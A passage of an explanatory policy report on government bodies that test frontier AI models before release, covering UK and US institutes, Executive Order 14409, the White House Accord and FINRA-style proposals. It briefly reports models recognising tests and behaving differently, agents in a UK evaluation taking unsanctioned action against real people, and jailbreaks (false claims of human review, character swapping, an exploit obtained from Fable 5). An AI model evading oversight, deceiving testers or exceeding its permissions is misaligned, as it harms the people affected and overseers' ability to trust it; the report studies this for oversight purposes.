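# Government bodies that test AI models before release: design, funding and accountability

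## Testing bodies and the terms used to judge them

Several governments now examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, before the public can use them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models. A testing body is a public or publicly overseen organisation that examines them before release. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre inside the US Department of Commerce. The US centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies give both bodies their models voluntarily, and neither body has power over release, meaning legal authority to delay, forbid or set conditions on a model's release. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about whether this arrangement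 is enough.

### What happens in a test

To begin a test, the developer signs an agreement with the testing body and supplies the model some time before launch. SecureWorld (2026), in *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, reported that developers sometimes give the US centre a version with reduced safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers can use this version to see what the model is able to do, then test the model with its safeguards in place to see how hard it is for a determined user to get at that ability.

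Testers can lose access that depends on goodwill. According to press reports in September 2026, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote in a letter that month that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

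The tests themselves look for dangerous capabilities and for weak safeguards. When the British government founded its institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas of work:

- help that a model could give to criminals or to people seeking chemical or biological weapons
- harm to society, such as manipulation and biased output
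- the strength of safeguards, which testers probe with automated attacks and attacks they write by hand
- loss of control, for instance a model that deceives its operators or copies itself to other computers

The remit has since narrowed. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament in the statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the institute's work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would concentrate on risks with security implications. The US remit is narrower still: NIST, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes unclassified evaluations with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent.)

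No test of this kind can certify a model as safe, and the British founding paper disclaimed any such aim. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of six AI oversight arrangements, Tony Rost gives two reasons for caution. Testers can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent, and frontier models can often recognise a test and behave differently during it. Rost cites accuracy of up to 80% in recognising tests. A bad result is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean one, which matters for any proposal to make a clean result a condition of release.

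Findings normally go to the developer first. Working with Anthropic, the US centre found that a user could get past the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic patched both weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before deployment, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The public learns less than developers do, and learns it later. AISI announced its first technical results in its *Fourth progress report*, and they came from tests in April 2024 on models already on the market. According to NIST, the US centre has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including DeepSeek V4 Pro.

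In Britain and the United States, the developer decides whether to release the model after testing. The British founding paper stated that the institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

### Setting standards, testing, deciding and supervising

Public argument about "AI testing" tends to run together four functions that separate organisations could perform.

Setting standards means deciding in advance what counts as too dangerous and how to measure it. Testing means taking those measurements on a particular model. Deciding on release means weighing the results against the benefits and then approving, refusing or delaying the release. Supervising means tracking what the developer changes after launch, what goes wrong, and how it uses its unreleased models internally.

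In the United States, NIST writes voluntary guidelines and supports voluntary technical standards, according to its *Artificial intelligence*. CAISI tests models, but the company decides whether to release them. Both national offices test some models after launch as well as before, but these repeat tests are occasional and don't amount to continuous supervision. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, as Rost notes, but doesn't give the state authority over deployment.

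A report by a committee of British MPs shows why it matters to separate setting safety thresholds, testing models and enforcing the rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to obtain models and of a power to halt deployment. The first gap on the list is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The committee had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law, in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Without a common threshold, testers have no agreed standard for deciding whether a model passes. The committee recommended that ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide how much risk society should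 accept, and that AISI supply technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the requirements and could delay or prohibit deployment.

The bypass in Anthropic's model shows why the deciding function matters. The US centre can only advise. It reported the weakness, and Anthropic agreed that it mattered and fixed it. If another developer were due to launch next week and its managers thought the same weakness was minor, the centre could repeat its warning but could not stop the launch. An agency with the powers that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds over medical devices could stop it. The developer would need authorisation before it could sell, and the agency could withhold this until the developer demonstrated a fix. If the weakness came to light after launch, the agency could order a recall.

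Power over release does not guarantee good supervision, however. Rost judges the FDA the strongest in his sample at holding companies to account, but finds that it relies heavily on manufacturers to report their own problems once a device is on the market. Recalls after authorisation suggest that its reviewers miss some faults. An AI agency with the power to block launches could likewise fail to monitor models after release.

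### The bodies in late 2026

The first institutes date from November 2023. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the first global AI safety summit, and NIST set up a US institute of the same name after an executive order by President Biden (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). By spring 2024 Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the EU's AI Office was preparing to evaluate frontier models (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Safety first?*). President Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name that February, and in June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed much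 the same. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which joined Anthropic and OpenAI. In July the British government dissolved the British institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Verdict, *The fall of DSIT*). In September Trump directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), and CAISI became CAISSI.

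| Body | Parent body | Legal basis | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Voluntary agreements with developers | None |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | Ministerial decision; voluntary agreements | None |
| AI Office, European Union | European Commission | AI Act | No approval before release; the Act allows withdrawal of non-compliant systems |
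| Cyberspace Administration of China | Central government | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Security assessment and filing are legal requirements for the public services they cover |
| AI Safety Institute, Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | None |

China's 2023 measures apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". Carvao (2026) stresses in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* how closely the system serves information control and content restrictions. The Chinese system shows that a state can make AI companies submit to review before they serve the public, but it provides much less evidence about whether such a review catches a model that could help somebody attack a power grid.

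The EU's AI Act is law, but the institutions it relies on are so far only partly in place. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both national authorities the Act calls for, and he found implementation still uneven a year later.

The smaller institutes mostly expand their work through partnerships with other institutes. AISI announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart in 2024, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with the Australian institute on evaluation methods and share research findings. Such agreements help governments share knowledge but don't give any of them a right to access a company's unreleased model.

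### Independence, accountability, capture and standing

Four terms recur in arguments about how to build a testing body, and writers often use them loosely.

**Independence** is freedom from direction, both by ministers and by the companies under test. A body that takes no money from companies may still take orders from a politician who wants those companies to do well. ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings out of deference to the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, so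 deciding how independent to make a testing body involves a trade-off.

**Accountability** is the duty to explain and justify decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Rost takes three conditions for it from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone must be able to observe the conduct (information), demand a justification for it (debate), and impose consequences if the justification fails (judgment). In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the US centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Their question is an example of debate, but the missing reports make the centre's conduct harder to observe, and judgment depends on whether Congress is willing to use its control of law and money. Developers may also have to answer to the testing body, while the testing body answers to a legislature, and a country can have one of these forms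 of accountability without the other. In Britain MPs can question AISI, but Rost finds no rule that requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company refuses to give AISI a model before release.

**Capture** occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It can happen without bribery, since an overseer that depends on companies for access, information and future jobs may come to see things their way. Critics of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, complained that its drafting gave industry more access than civil society. CAISI is meant to evaluate American companies' models for national-security risks, but also to serve as industry's main contact in government and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. These duties conflict, but the conflict would amount to capture only if the duty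 to promote the industry began to shape what the testers look for or report.

**Standing** is a recognised right to take part in a testing decision: to request tests, see results, be consulted or object. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, comes close to having it, because the government set up a criminal misuse team at AISI to work jointly with the ministry. A health regulator's position is weaker. The institute's founding paper says it will share findings with regulators "appropriately", which leaves the choice with the institute. In the United States, NIST's list of CAISI's partners includes the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the intelligence community, but no health agency. The list is not exhaustive, and CAISI may well consult health officials, but standing would entitle them to take part without waiting to be asked.

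### Four ways to build a testing body

Proposals for what should come next fall into four broad positions.

The first would keep voluntary testing inside government and strengthen it. Its supporters can point to weaknesses that developers fixed, and to speed. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has said that government reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks".

A second group would move the work to a standards body that the industry pays for and government oversees. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a public regulator.

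Others, including the British committee, want a public agency that can delay or block a release. Carvao, who supports narrow testing before release, warns that it could gradually become a licensing regime unless legislators set clear limits, timetables and rights of appeal.

The fourth position would give a formal role in testing to sector regulators, the authorities responsible for a single field such as health, banking or energy, including ministries with regulatory duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2024 that AISI should have statutory powers to test models together with those regulators, in the settings where people use them. This combination of statutory powers and joint testing suggests that the fourth position is compatible with any of the other three.

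The disagreements are about who directs the testers, who pays them, whether anyone must act on their findings, and who holds them accountable for their mistakes.

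## Voluntary testing inside government

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue first that governments can start it without passing a law. British ministers set up AISI by their own decision in November 2023. Rost notes that the proposed Frontier AI Bill, which would make testing compulsory, had not passed by early 2026. If ministers had waited for it, Britain would have spent more than two years without a testing body.

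Agreements are also quick to change. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the US centre's newest agreements in May 2026, describes them as "drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". A centre that wants to test for a new danger can raise it with the companies right away, whereas a regulator may have to rewrite its rules and consult on them first.

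Supporters expect companies to tell a partner more than they would tell an enforcer. One sign of this openness is that developers give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and NIST credits the exchange of information with "voluntary product improvements". *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) lends some indirect support by citing legal scholars who warn that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from writing down its models' risks, because the record might help somebody prove negligence. Such a company would presumably be even more guarded with an agency that could punish it. But neither Britain nor the United States has such an agency for frontier models, so nobody can directly compare what companies tell a partner with what they tell an enforcer.

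Secret intelligence is the government advantage that private testers would find hardest to match. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from across government can take part. These evaluators also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who specialise in AI and national security. An official who knows which industrial control systems foreign hackers are probing can check whether a model would help to attack those systems, which the developer can't do because it lacks that information.

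### Executive Order 14409

The main US attempt to turn this position into a procedure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could reduce America's technological lead.

Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to design the scheme. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The scheme has four steps.

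1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
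3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality and security requirements protect the developer's intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

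The last step gives defenders a head start over attackers, who could also use a model that is good at finding software flaws. A power company that gets the model first can repair its systems before attackers have the same help. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which is before public release, though news reports often described it as running until the release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three would comply. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

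The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. CAISI might still test such a model under a separate agreement with the developer.

Trump also ruled out using the scheme as a basis for licensing. Under section 3(c), nothing in it may "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause only stops agencies from using that section to create such a requirement. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5 preserves the authority departments already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

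The departments had until 1 August to decide which models the scheme would cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its September *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the administration to publish the framework. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order has no public definition of a covered model, that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and that there are no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A hospital that wanted early access, for example, would not know how to qualify. The federation recommends that NIST publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs.

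### The CAISI agreements

CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role in the order, and BGR Group notes that the commerce secretary was added to the list of people to consult only after the May draft. The centre's own work depends on agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research.

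NIST reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. This is good evidence that companies will repeatedly hand over unreleased models, and the arrangement has survived a change of president. It is much weaker evidence that the tests make a difference, because NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release, how many led a developer to change something, or how many frontier models were released without being evaluated. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release, and how, rather than on how many models it has evaluated.

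The renegotiation also shows a drawback of flexibility. A new administration could change the terms of testing without a vote in Congress, and a later one could do so again.

### How the UK AI Security Institute works

AISI has no legal powers, so its staff depend on companies finding the work useful. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker quotes the institute's description of its purpose as partly to inform governments and partly "to help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems".

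Like the US centre, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with some of their protections removed. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off.

A testing body that works with dangerous models under loose restrictions needs very good security, whatever legal powers it has. On 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The team found that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI disclosed the incident itself.

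The UK AI Security Institute also has a red team, staff who act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected one. That comparison covers only certain categories of malicious request, and the red team found weaknesses in every system it tested.

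Good relations with a developer can give the institute access to models that nobody outside the company has used. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute published results from tests of how well several Anthropic models, including an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, followed their users' intentions.

Whittaker recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government red teams deep access to their systems that same year, and that both companies then reported working with AISI and CAISI to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. This is the best-documented case of British tests contributing to a change in safeguards, but the British contribution is hard to separate from the American one. SecureWorld links the most specific fixes on record, for the flaws involving false claims of human review and swapped characters, to Anthropic's work with the US centre. The UK government reports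 that safeguards are improving and that AISI continues to work with companies on them, but the improvement could also have come from developers investing in safeguards for their own reasons.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the Trump administration added a second voluntary arrangement, in which companies check themselves. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

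- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent the model from hacking into systems or reaching them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
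- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories accepted only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

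The first version had no timetable. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives and agreed dates (CNA, 2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
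| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Until the standards are in place, auditors would have little to measure a company against except its own plans. The commitment on board committees is also weaker than the others, because a company can fulfill it by trying to hold the meeting, even if it fails.

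The two US arrangements have different members. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in NIST's May announcement.

### Hired auditors and government testers

An external auditor under the Accord has a different job from a government tester. Suppose a developer builds a filter to block requests for help with attacks on power grids. The auditor would check that the filter is running, that its alerts reach the right team and that the team responds. If so, the auditor can give the company a good report. A government tester would first test the model without the filter to find out how much damage it could help someone do to a grid, then try to get past the filter using methods that hostile states are known to favour.

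The auditor and the government tester could each miss problems the other would catch. The auditor might approve a filter that runs perfectly but doesn't recognise a new kind of attack. The government tester might find that attack but never learn that nobody at the company reads the alerts at weekends. The Accord allows for either an auditor or an evaluator, so a company could also hire an outside evaluator to test the model, but a private evaluator would not normally have access to classified intelligence.

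The company also has more control over a hired auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not create a common government-appointed auditor or settle on one method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board.

Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. The two have an interest in the matter, because they are campaigning for an independent body to handle such reports, but the experience is first-hand. CAISI and AISI can't order repairs either. When they find a serious flaw, though, someone in government knows about it, and the government may have other powers to use.

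### Why companies might keep cooperating

The main objection to voluntary testing is that a company can refuse access, or withdraw it after years of cooperation. A developer would be most tempted to do so when testing matters most, for instance when it has a very capable model ready and a rival is about to launch. For this reason, Rost rates AISI as "failing" on the power to correct or halt the systems it examines. His ratings are one person's judgement, but companies' legal freedom to refuse or withdraw access is not in dispute.

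Supporters reply that companies gain enough from testing to keep taking part. They get free work from skilled attackers and a chance to influence what governments regard as safe. Ronald Lewis, a security executive quoted by SecureWorld, adds that taking part lets companies appear responsible and stimulates demand for security products. These incentives are real, but a company that took part mainly for the publicity might lose interest once a test threatened to embarrass it.

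Events in June 2026 revealed a stronger incentive. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic disputed the order, as Fortune (2026) reported, but had to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

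Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Even so, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks suspect requests, and reported that this stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Miami Herald, although a voluntary system would not normally involve government approval.

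OpenAI had a similar but milder experience when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, calling this "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" in a statement reported by The National (2026), but added that it did not want such a rollout to become a long-term solution. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. By 8 July the company had clearance for a wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

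Both cases offer supporters of voluntary testing some encouragement. CAISI finished its work within weeks, and the companies supplied staff and information. Anthropic later promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power for government tests.

But the cases weaken other parts of the argument. Anthropic made those promises just after the government had forced its models offline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies open up only to a partner with no power over them. Anthropic had already worked with US testers for nearly two years, though, so the pressure can't fully explain its cooperation. The government used existing law to get this result, so these episodes are weak evidence of how companies would behave if only testing were at stake. Both companies also wanted more predictability. Anthropic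 called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally", and OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases.

The incentives are weaker in Britain. AISI can offer expertise and a good reputation, but Britain can't use US export controls against an American company. Even a willing company may hold back if its own government asks it to let US testers go first.

### A record of access

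Governments could settle much of this argument by keeping a public record of access. Britain has no requirement to report refusals, as Rost found, and NIST's count of evaluations leaves out the models that CAISI never saw. A useful record would include:

- every frontier model that a developer released, whether or not the testing body examined it
- the date on which testers asked for access, the date on which they got it and the date of launch
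- the version they received, and whether they could test it without safeguards
- every refusal, delay or early end to access, with the company's reason
- each serious finding, with a note of whether the developer fixed it before launch, fixed it later or left it alone
- any threat or formal restriction by the government at the time

The pattern of cooperation would matter more than the number of tests. Forty successful tests would offer little reassurance if the one refusal concerned the most capable model of the year. If testing periods shrank whenever two companies were racing to launch, the objection to voluntary testing would look right. If developers repeatedly postponed launches to fix problems testers had found, at real cost and without being threatened, the case for voluntary testing would be much stronger than it is now.

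Most of this would not require publishing dangerous flaws. The testing body could release dates and refusals promptly and hold back technical details until the developer had fixed the flaws. Deciding which models belong in the record is harder. Under Executive Order 14409, a classified process sets the threshold for a covered model, so outsiders can't tell which models the government should have seen. The record would need its own public threshold, perhaps based on the computing power used in training or on a model's scores in published tests. AISI and the US centre could start keeping a record by agreement with the companies, and a company's refusal to appear in it would be informative.

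## An industry-funded standards body under government oversight

The export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 pushed several AI executives towards another arrangement, in which the industry funds its own overseer under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He called the June episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

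### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for securities brokers. The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. Any model that reached the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", whichever country it came from and whether or not the public could download it. Models below the threshold, including most of those built by startups and universities, would be exempt.

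Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label because it carries prestige. He may be right while review is voluntary, but once frontier models have to pass review before launch, a developer near the threshold could save time and trouble by scoring just below it.

In the first phase, developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests related to national security. Other tests would examine AI agents' behavior, such as whether a model tries to get around its safeguards or shows signs of deception. Testers would also check for good practice, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and human-readable reasoning.

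The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every three months at first, and drop any that had become too easy. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers could not train a model to pass them.

In the second phase, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis writes that this "could quickly follow" once the tests have proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety research organisation LawZero, objected to this gap. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. The first phase resembles what the US centre at NIST already does,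 with a different source of money, but the second would give a private body power over release.

Hassabis would go further if the danger grew, and let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest case for this plan. Hassabis warned that such models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, Axios reported. A condition on US deployment could keep American cloud companies from offering a foreign model that had failed its review, but it would do little to stop a user in Texas from downloading the same model from a server abroad.

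### The Treasury plan and what became of it

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already considering something similar. According to the report, which Claims Journal republished as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets. Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks, and AI companies wanted consistency from the government. The plan would give both industries a larger role in setting safety standards. The report did not specify what the tests would be, who would fund the body or what the SEC would do.

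The idea had unusually broad support that month. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. President Trump did not agree to it. A Wall Street Journal investigation, syndicated in the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, attributes this to separate conversations the president had with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. The three executives asked who would run the body,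 warned that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and preferred the administration's existing light-touch approach. The account relies on unnamed sources but is consistent with later events.

On 29 September Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord instead. As in Hassabis's idea, companies pay for their own checks and meet to set standards, but the Accord leaves out the public regulator that would approve those standards and supervise the checks.

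Bessent still has a say in the policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names him as a member of the group that Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring, so its report is due at the start of February 2027. Its early work points away from a new regulator. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its task as considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. Later talks between officials and the companies were about carrying out the Accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Hassabis had hoped that his proposed standards body would be working before the end of the year.

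### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but US law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join it. Its examiners can inspect these firms and demand documents and testimony from their staff. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

Member firms fund FINRA through annual charges, based on each firm's revenue and number of registered staff, and through fees on certain trades. Because these payments are compulsory, a firm cannot withhold funding in protest at an investigation.

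FINRA must file each rule it proposes with the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes, including many fee changes, take effect when FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

The board includes people from the industry, and member firms elect some of them. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber them, however.

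Suppose FINRA's examiners find a brokerage selling risky products to retired customers who don't understand them. FINRA's enforcement staff can settle with the firm, which is how most cases end, or file a complaint. If they file a complaint, the case goes to a panel, usually made up of a professional hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

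The AI proposals copy some of this design but leave out most of the parts that give FINRA its force.

| Part | FINRA | AI proposals of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Legal requirement for most brokers | Voluntary at first; passing review later becomes a condition of US deployment |
| Access | Power to demand records and testimony | Developers share models voluntarily; no power to demand them |
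| Fees | Compulsory, under a published formula | Hassabis: mostly from industry, no formula; Treasury plan: undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Hassabis: federal oversight, no agency named; Treasury plan: SEC, role unclear |
| Board | Outsiders outnumber industry governors | Hassabis: majority independent; Treasury plan: no details reported |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None described, apart from keeping a model that fails off the US market in the second phase |
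| Appeals | Internal council, SEC, federal court | None described |

Hassabis made his case in a short essay, and a detailed bill could fill many of these gaps, but some need an act of Congress. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority concerns securities, and in July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the SEC, or anyone else, could compel AI developers to join a similar body.

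The number of members also differs. FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 firms, so it can lose one without much harm to its budget. A frontier AI body might have fewer than ten members. If one paid a fifth of the costs and threatened to leave during the voluntary phase, the staff could reasonably worry about their jobs.

### Separating standards, infrastructure and evaluation

The fullest response to these gaps came nine days after Hassabis's essay, from a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, a former chief AI adviser at NIST and a specialist in digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, regard FINRA as a reasonable starting point. They set out five problems that its designers would have to solve:

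- How can the body stay independent of the companies that pay for it? A public majority on the board helps, but the authors warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest while the majority survives on paper.
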